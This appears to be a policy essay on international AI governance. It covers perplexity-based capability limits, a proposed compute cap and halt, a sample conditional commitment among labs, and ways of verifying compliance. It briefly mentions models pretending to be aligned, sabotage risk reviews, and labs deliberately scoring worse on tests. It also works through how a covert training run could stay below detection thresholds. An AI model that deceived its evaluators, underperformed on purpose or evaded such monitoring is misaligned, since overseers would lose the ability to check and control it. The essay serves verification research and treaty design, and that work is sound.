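A capability limit would stop developers at an agreed level until they had solved a particular safety problem. Amodei's fifth principle for legislation would let the government block a model's training or use if its abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). OpenAI would have the labs themselves agree on the limits and has proposed a way to measure them.

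That measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published scores for how well the company's models predict its internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, where a lower score means better prediction. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37 percent and GPT-4 gave it 40 percent.

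Small drops in score seem to bring large gains in ability. Pachocki writes that strong abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared once scores fell below 0.8, and that a model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He also thinks that AI could make many discoveries about pretraining in quick succession as early as 2027, which would lower scores faster than safety research could keep up.

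Sam Altman wants developers to agree on a first limit on capability, and on what they must achieve before they pass it. One possible condition is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. He has not proposed a number for the limit or a date (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*). He calls limits on capability "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

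Pachocki lists four problems with the measure:

- Labs use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses progress made after pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason step by step.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score. Close to it, a tiny improvement could mean a large gain in ability.

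Perplexity's most serious omission for an agreement is progress after pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, points out that on OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, mostly because of reasoning and other later training. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed GPT-5.2. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations, and an agreement would need them.

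The comparison problem looks easier to solve. Microsoft has already tested a model on OpenAI's text, using OpenAI's method of splitting text into tokens. The model scored 0.819, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Labs that split text differently could measure bits per byte instead. Suppose one lab splits a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens and scores 0.80 per token, while another splits it into 200 tokens and scores 0.95. The second lab's score looks worse, but its total for the passage is 190 compared with 200, so its model predicted the passage better.

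A binding limit would also give labs a reason to do badly on the test. They have spent years trying to lower their scores, but under a limit a lab would gain by making its model look worse than it is. It could submit an early version of the model, or leave text like the test's out of the training data. The two sides would need several secret test texts, in Chinese, English and code. Open weights would help with Chinese models, since anyone can score a pretrained model once its developer has published it, but they wouldn't help with unpublished models.

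A limit at 0.70 would stop whichever lab reached it first and let the others catch up. This gives Chinese developers reason to like it and an American government that wants to stay ahead reason to reject it. Anthropic had not published its own scores by the beginning of December. thezvi suspects that securities law may prevent the company from publishing them until 14 December because it has just listed its shares.

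### A cap on compute and a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted an international agreement that combines a compute cap with a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would be the first members of an executive council, which could later admit other powerful states.

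The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 of them would take a week to reach the 10²² threshold and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore train a modest model unnoticed but would struggle to train a large one.

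The cap is low by current standards. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so nobody could legally train a model with that much compute again, although people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. The figure could change during negotiations or after the agreement took effect.

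Developers can still find better methods under a compute cap. The same institute earlier estimated that the compute needed for a given capability halves every two to three months. At that rate, developers could train a model as good as R1 under the cap within about six months. The draft therefore also restricts research that advances frontier AI or would make the agreement harder to check. Scher and colleagues want these restrictions to be as narrow as possible and cite nuclear and chemical weapons research as a precedent. But AI research needs no rare material, and much of it looks the same whether the goal is a better translation tool or a superintelligence.

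Under the draft, the halt would last until people could build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues think might take decades. An agreement that long needs careful exit rules, because a country that left would still have its chips and could start training at once. A long notice period would help only if monitoring continued throughout, and the other countries would need to know in advance when they could resume training.

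Scher and colleagues also admit that inspectors could leak secrets and that the agreement would delay useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, give up the American lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They accept that the political will does not exist yet, and offer a staged version that builds up to the full agreement.

Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That objection is much weaker against a verifiable halt that includes China. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. Amodei's other objections would remain, since he also thinks that AI has great benefits and that developers can build it safely.

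Other critics think Amodei's proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). But an American law could not bind Chinese developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that even if both countries stopped, the closest developer elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years.

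### A sample conditional commitment

A conditional commitment is a promise to act that binds only if named rivals do the same. One for a waiting period might read:

> For 60 days after we finish training a model that beats our previous best on the agreed test, we will use that model for safety and security research but not to develop a more capable model. This promise binds us only while at least two of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and at least two of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, have made it. Any other developer may join on the same terms. We may withdraw with 30 days' notice, and the promise ends on 31 December 2027 unless we renew it.

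American labs would probably need their government to order or authorise an agreement, because of antitrust law. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require American companies to pace frontier development, with almost no further preparation.

The condition removes the danger of going first, because a lab that signs and finds no partners is not bound. But if the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, each would still gain by signing and then secretly using its new model, so there must be a way to check that labs keep the promise.

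Each lab starts its own 60-day wait when it finishes training, so it could delay the wait by describing a finished model as still in training. The wait should instead start when the lab first uses the model for anything but testing, and the lab should not be able to use it for capability research before then. The phrase "beats our previous best" is also too broad, because a trivial update would trigger a two-month wait. The labs could agree on a minimum improvement, but they should measure it against the last model that completed a wait. Otherwise, a lab could avoid the wait by making ten small improvements that each fell just below the minimum.

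If all six named labs had to sign, any one of them could block the agreement. If each had an 80 percent chance of signing, independently of the others, all six would sign only 26 percent of the time, but the draft's condition of two from each country would be met 80 percent of the time. That condition would also let one American and one Chinese lab stay outside and race. OpenAI and Anthropic might find it hard to accept Google staying outside, and they could insist on naming it as a required member, which would give Google a veto.

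ByteDance could stay out while it trained a powerful model, immediately use that model to start on the next one, and then join. The other labs would probably still want it in. They could require a new member to stop using any model until 60 days after it was finished. This would slightly inconvenience the new member but would not force it to undo work.

If Alibaba published a new model's weights on the tenth day of its wait, the draft would bar Alibaba from using the model for capability research but leave everyone else free to do so. The labs could extend the ban to one another's published models, although outsiders could still use them. Or they could all agree to keep weights private until the wait was over. American labs rarely publish their best models and would lose almost nothing under this second option, so Chinese labs could fairly ask for something in return, such as a longer wait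 for models that stay closed. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, so a 60-day wait would be a much larger sacrifice for it.

**When it ends.** The 30-day notice period is a mistake, because a lab could give notice a month before it finished a model and never have to wait. The agreement should therefore still cover any model whose training began before the lab gave notice. The final date creates the same problem, since a lab could time its best model for the last week of December 2027. The labs could apply the same rule to that date and decide on renewal by June, so that no lab had to plan a large training run without knowing whether its rivals would still be bound when the run finished.

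## Checking that the other side complies

An American lab that had signed the 60-day commitment could not tell from outside whether Alibaba was already using its newest model to develop the next one, and Alibaba could not tell whether OpenAI was doing the same. Inspectors could help even if they sometimes made mistakes. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival will keep its word, and needs to be 50 percent sure, as in the worked example at D = 100. If inspectors never accuse an honest lab and catch a dishonest one at least 57 percent of the time, then by Bayes' rule a clean report is enough to make the lab 50 percent sure.

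But a lab that meant to cheat would choose the route it thought inspectors watched least. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), therefore treats a system of checks as only about as strong as its weakest part. The 57 percent has to hold for that part too.

### What someone would have to observe

The activities that an agreement might cover leave very different traces:

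- **Large training runs** need thousands of chips for months, so they involve big buildings, a lot of electricity and records of purchases. An outsider who finds the building still can't tell whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers.
- **The use of AI in AI research** takes place inside a lab's software. In Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, one of the authors of the draft halt agreement cites an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Nobody could reliably find clusters that small.
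- **Tests before release** are easy to repeat on a published model. To show that the lab ran them in time, and on the same model that it released, inspectors need dated records or a witness.
- **The security of model weights** is hard to judge without looking for weaknesses, and a list of weaknesses would be valuable to a thief. Baker and colleagues mostly leave company security out of their scope, but note that staff could report whether their colleagues follow obvious security rules.

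Inspectors would have to confirm that a lab had declared all its computing and described it accurately. Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for doing this, including Wasil and colleagues' *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024) and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). Both include on-site inspectors, short-notice inspections, a register of chips, satellites, power monitoring and whistleblowers. The Oxford report adds monitoring devices on or beside the chips and cryptographic proof of what a lab trained. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals focus more on chips inspectors already know about than on finding hidden ones.

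The main methods differ in what they could give away to a rival and in how soon anyone could use them:

| Method | What a rival might learn | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Research plans, training methods, unreleased models | Under way at Anthropic |
| Counting and locating chips | How much compute a lab has, and where | Possible now for large sites |
| Inspecting data centres | Capacity, layout and perhaps hardware designs | Needs consent more than new technology |
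| Records of what chips computed | Little if the cryptography works, but data, code or weights if it fails | Research designs |
| Hardware that enforces limits | Little in principle, but a hidden flaw could expose everything on the chip | Some security features exist; the rest needs development |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever the person knows | Could start quickly |
| Intelligence gathering | Whatever an agency can obtain | In use, with unknown success |

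### Evaluators inside the lab

Embedded evaluators read internal documents, use internal tools and question staff, so they can compare what a lab does with what it promised. Amodei wants them to examine training processes as well as finished models, and to report incidents. To check a 60-day wait, they could look up which model the engineers were using for research. This is the only method in the table that could cover all four activities, at least if the lab cooperated.

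METR reviewed Anthropic's work from outside before it began working inside the company. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. The following year, Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. METR was therefore willing to publicly contradict a company that had given it privileged access. METR accepts no payment for this work, according to its *Featured Research*, although AI companies give it access to their models.

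Since October 2026, Anthropic has sorted its evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier study a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms, CNA reports. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Only METR is in the top tier, which gives it access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined beforehand. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

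Anthropic has also set out four conditions for evaluators, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Evaluators need the expertise to notice when a test has failed, for example because a model is only pretending to be aligned. They also need financial and operational independence, enough access to see how the company trained its models and how the safeguards work, and freedom to publish.

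Anthropic's arrangement only partly meets the access condition. The company normally withholds model architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, though it says it tries to share it when the stakes justify doing so. It also considers information about compute and training commercially sensitive. If Anthropic agreed to a compute cap, a rival might see METR's conclusion that the company had complied but not the compute figures behind it.

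OpenAI is further behind. In mid-October, UA.News still described OpenAI's plan for embedded evaluators as a promise. METR's August investigation of the Hugging Face attack let outsiders closely examine one incident at OpenAI, but that is much less than continuing access.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell calls the arrangement a pilot and says that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. Anthropic compares METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but Krell points out that those banks get whole teams with rotating staff. He wants the number of evaluators to grow as models become more capable. Unlike banks, the labs also choose their own evaluators. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with their staff and to let evaluators disclose any limits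 on their access.

Choosing an evaluator is even harder between countries. Zhipu may not believe an American nonprofit that vouches for an American lab, and Anthropic may not believe Shanghai AI Laboratory when it vouches for Zhipu. The two governments could appoint a mixed team, but its Chinese members might need US export licences to see the relevant documents. It would be simpler to start with each country's evaluators assessing labs in their own country against a common checklist, then answering the other side's questions about how they reached their conclusions. Neither arrangement would catch a lab that hid a whole project from its evaluators.

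### Counting and locating chips

To count new chips, inspectors would start at the few factories that can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. They would also need access to Chinese factories, because China is making more of its own AI chips.

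Existing chips are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but has identified the buildings for only 15 percent of them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. A million chips would be enough for several very large secret clusters.

Satellites can help find large data centres because their cooling equipment is distinctive. A site with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts (MW) and has cooling towers or large chillers that are unusual for a building of its size. With 1,000 chips, the cooling units resemble those of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one study of satellite images, a classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small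 sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip threshold rests on this single open study. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Inspectors could also search electricity records for a large load that stays constant day and night. But cryptocurrency miners and some factories have similar loads, and the search would need help from power companies, which a government hiding a data centre would not allow.

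### A covert training run

Suppose a developer secretly wants to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit in the draft halt agreement. It uses H100 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and gets 40 percent of that speed in practice. It is willing to wait 180 days. With 86,400 seconds in a day, it needs

10²⁶ / (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 × 180) ≈ 16,000 chips.

At one kilowatt per chip, including cooling, the site would draw about 16 MW. The chips would cost roughly $500 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. The same assumptions give these figures for other runs:

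| Size of run (FLOP) | Chips for 180 days | Power | If nobody tries to hide the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 160 | 0.16 MW | Looks like an ordinary commercial building |
| 10²⁵ | 1,600 | 1.6 MW | Satellites would probably miss it |
| 10²⁶ | 16,000 | 16 MW | Satellites would probably find it |
| 10²⁷ | 160,000 | 160 MW | Very hard to miss |

The developer in the example would therefore risk discovery. If it took 18 months instead of six, it would need only about 5,400 chips and would draw less than the 10 MW at which satellites work well. It could also disguise the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out concealed clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the largest would be difficult to hide.

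A training run as large as the one that produced DeepSeek's R1 would need only about 640 chips for six months. Satellites could help enforce a limit on the largest runs, but enforcing a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would depend almost entirely on chip registers, informants and spies.

Algorithmic progress makes detection harder every year, because developers learn to reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute required fell threefold a year, the 16,000 chips would become 5,400 after one year and 1,800 after two, and the site would drop below 10 MW in about five months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's estimates imply a much faster fall. At the slower of its two rates, the requirement would halve every 2.9 months, so the 16,000 chips would become about 900 in a year and the site would drop below 10 MW in two months. Better chips would shrink the site further.

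An agreement that also restricted research would slow this decline. Scher guesses that if governments made frontier AI research a crime, the effort going into it would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Even then, negotiators would have to keep lowering any FLOP limit to cover the same dangerous abilities, and each reduction would bring smaller and less visible sites under the rules.

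### Establishing what the chips computed

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they have to learn what its chips are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten think constant physical access, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic would be enough, because inspectors who were still in doubt could cut the power to the whole site. Cutting the power would enforce a halt, but it is a crude way to enforce a cap, because it would also stop the smaller runs that the cap allows.

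Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a more selective system:

1. At random moments, each chip's built-in software saves the part of the model in its memory and computes a hash of it. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes but doesn't reveal the data.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
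3. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer produces the transcript of the run it came from. Inspectors verify that the recorded training would really have led to that version of the model, and then check the run against the rules.

Inspectors can expose a forbidden run by examining just one of its chips. Suppose the run lasts a year and uses a fraction q of the world's chips, and each of those chips has a 95 percent chance of having saved a snapshot recently. After inspectors examine n chips, the probability that they have missed the run is (1 − 0.95q)ⁿ. To reduce this to 10 percent, they need to examine about 2.4/q chips.

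Shavit estimated how many chip inspections it would take to catch a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The run would use about one chip in 100,000, so catching it would take roughly 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

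Checking today's 20.2 million chips, treating each as an H100, would take about 154 inspectors. With the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, it would take more than 1,500. If algorithmic progress forced negotiators to cut the limit to a third of its previous level every year, the number of inspectors would have to triple every year. Shavit's method also guarantees detection only for runs at least twice as large as the limit, because snapshots from the permitted part of a run do not prove a violation.

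Shavit acknowledged that this design has unsolved problems. Many existing chips lack the necessary security features. Companies use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way to tell that work from training. A developer might also try to forge a transcript.

Newer work reduces the need to trust the chip. Baker and colleagues describe power sensors and network taps, which copy the data that chips exchange. Inspectors could use these to check whether a lab's declared work accounts for all the activity. A lab could fit some versions to the chips it already has. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data that enters or leaves a cluster, without relying on a processor that both sides have to trust. Inspectors would still have to interpret the recordings, and the method would not cover hidden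 clusters.

Hardware could also enforce a rule directly. A chip might stop working unless its owner renewed a licence, run only approved models, or exchange data with other chips too slowly for a large training run. Such limits would work between inspections. But Shavit warns that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can eventually defeat its protections, so inspectors would still have to look for tampering. Whoever issued the licences could also shut down a rival's industry. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any such action. Even so, neither government would have much reason to let the other install a way to shut down chips in its data centres.

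In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that a determined state could get around all of these technical methods until engineers made substantial progress. Engineers still lacked, among other things, tamper-proof enclosures, suitable taps and sensors, and small computing clusters that both sides could guard. Baker and colleagues wanted governments and companies to pay for pilot projects and hire people to try to break the designs.

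### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Governments could use existing methods to encourage whistleblowers. Scher points to the example of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He suggests a government could also offer asylum to an informant's family.

The value of a whistleblowing programme depends on how many people know the secret. As a made-up example, suppose each person who knew about a covert training run independently had a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a year. The chance that at least one would report it is 64 percent if 50 people knew, and 18 percent if ten did. The real chance would depend heavily on the country, since an engineer at a secret Chinese government site would risk far more than an OpenAI employee who called a journalist. Inspectors could also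 interview staff, as they can under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but lie detectors are too unreliable to establish whether someone is telling the truth.

Intelligence agencies can look for covert projects without the other side's permission. They can follow chip purchases, intercept communications and watch for leading researchers who change jobs and stop publishing. Scher estimates that the researchers who matter number in the tens of thousands, few enough that watching them is feasible. But the agencies' findings are hard to use in public, because an agency that shows its evidence may lose its source. A government that wanted to leave the agreement could also falsely claim to have secret evidence of a violation.

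Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence would be the best ways to find covert research. Both become less effective as AI systems do more of the research, because a project that needs only chips and a few trusted people has fewer people who could reveal it. Agencies could still test a rival's published models for improvements that its permitted research didn't explain, but a surprising score would only be a reason to investigate.

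### Checking without exposing secrets

Inspectors who learn enough to be sure that a lab complied may also learn how to copy its work. After the dispute over distillation, an American lab is very unlikely to show the Chinese government its training code. A Chinese lab that feared sanctions would be just as reluctant to reveal where it got its chips.

Most proposals would give the inspector a conclusion without the material behind it. Under Shavit's scheme, the developer hands over hashes and the two sides jointly run a secure check of the transcript. Servers can be moved to a neutral site without their storage drives, so no foreign inspector has to enter the data centre. Baker and colleagues propose repeating some of the declared work on a small cluster that both sides guard. The two sides would still have to agree on whose chips to use in that cluster, since a supplier could hide a back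 door in them.

To check compliance with rules about AI research, an AI system could scan a lab's code, experiment logs and requests to its own models, and report only possible violations to inspectors. This would suit a 60-day wait well. If engineers asked the new model to design a training method on day 20, the scanner would flag the request without showing inspectors the method. But inspectors would have to know that the lab had sent every request through the scanner, and that nobody had fooled or altered it. They would also need to cover nearly all the relevant chips, because a model can do research on a fairly small cluster.

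Labs can instead limit what people are allowed to repeat. Clubic reports that METR's six evaluators at Anthropic have signed binding agreements, and that even METR colleagues working with the company on other projects cannot see what they see. These restrictions protect Anthropic from accidental leaks but not from spies, so they would reassure a company dealing with an American nonprofit much more than one dealing with a foreign government.

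Rivals could first try these methods on models that are no longer secret. Alibaba could train a small model, publish its weights and data, and let American researchers test whether Shavit's transcripts identify the training run. OpenAI could do the same with one of its open-weight models. If someone managed to forge a transcript, both sides would learn about the flaw before they depended on the method.

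### How far nuclear inspection is a guide

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, because the same centrifuges can make fuel for a reactor or material for a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 limited the spread of nuclear weapons without banning nuclear power. It let countries use nuclear power while the IAEA checked what they did with the technology. Shavit counts 33 countries that now have nuclear power and only nine that have nuclear weapons.

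The IAEA mostly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The United States and China would each be checking a direct competitor, as the United States and Russia did under the START treaties. Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random, which shows that rivals can accept intrusive inspections. But inspectors can count missiles without learning how to build them, while they might learn how to build an AI model by checking its training run in detail.

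A developer can also copy a forbidden AI model in minutes, whereas a country that wants a second nuclear bomb must produce more fissile material. Others can then run the copied model on ordinary hardware without anyone noticing, so inspectors have to catch the training run itself, preferably before it ends. The compute needed for a given AI capability also seems to shrink several-fold every year, unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb.

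The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member cannot refuse. No country has ever demanded one, perhaps because doing so amounts to a public accusation. Random inspections would suit American and Chinese labs better because they would not require an accusation.

The IAEA usually reports apparent violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any penalty against themselves. If inspectors found a covert training run in either country, the other's main remedy would be to leave the agreement and resume training. Much of the evidence, such as an unexplained electricity bill or a missing batch of chips, would be ambiguous. The agreement should give the accused side a fixed time to explain, perhaps through the official incident channel, and state which limits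 stay in force during that time.
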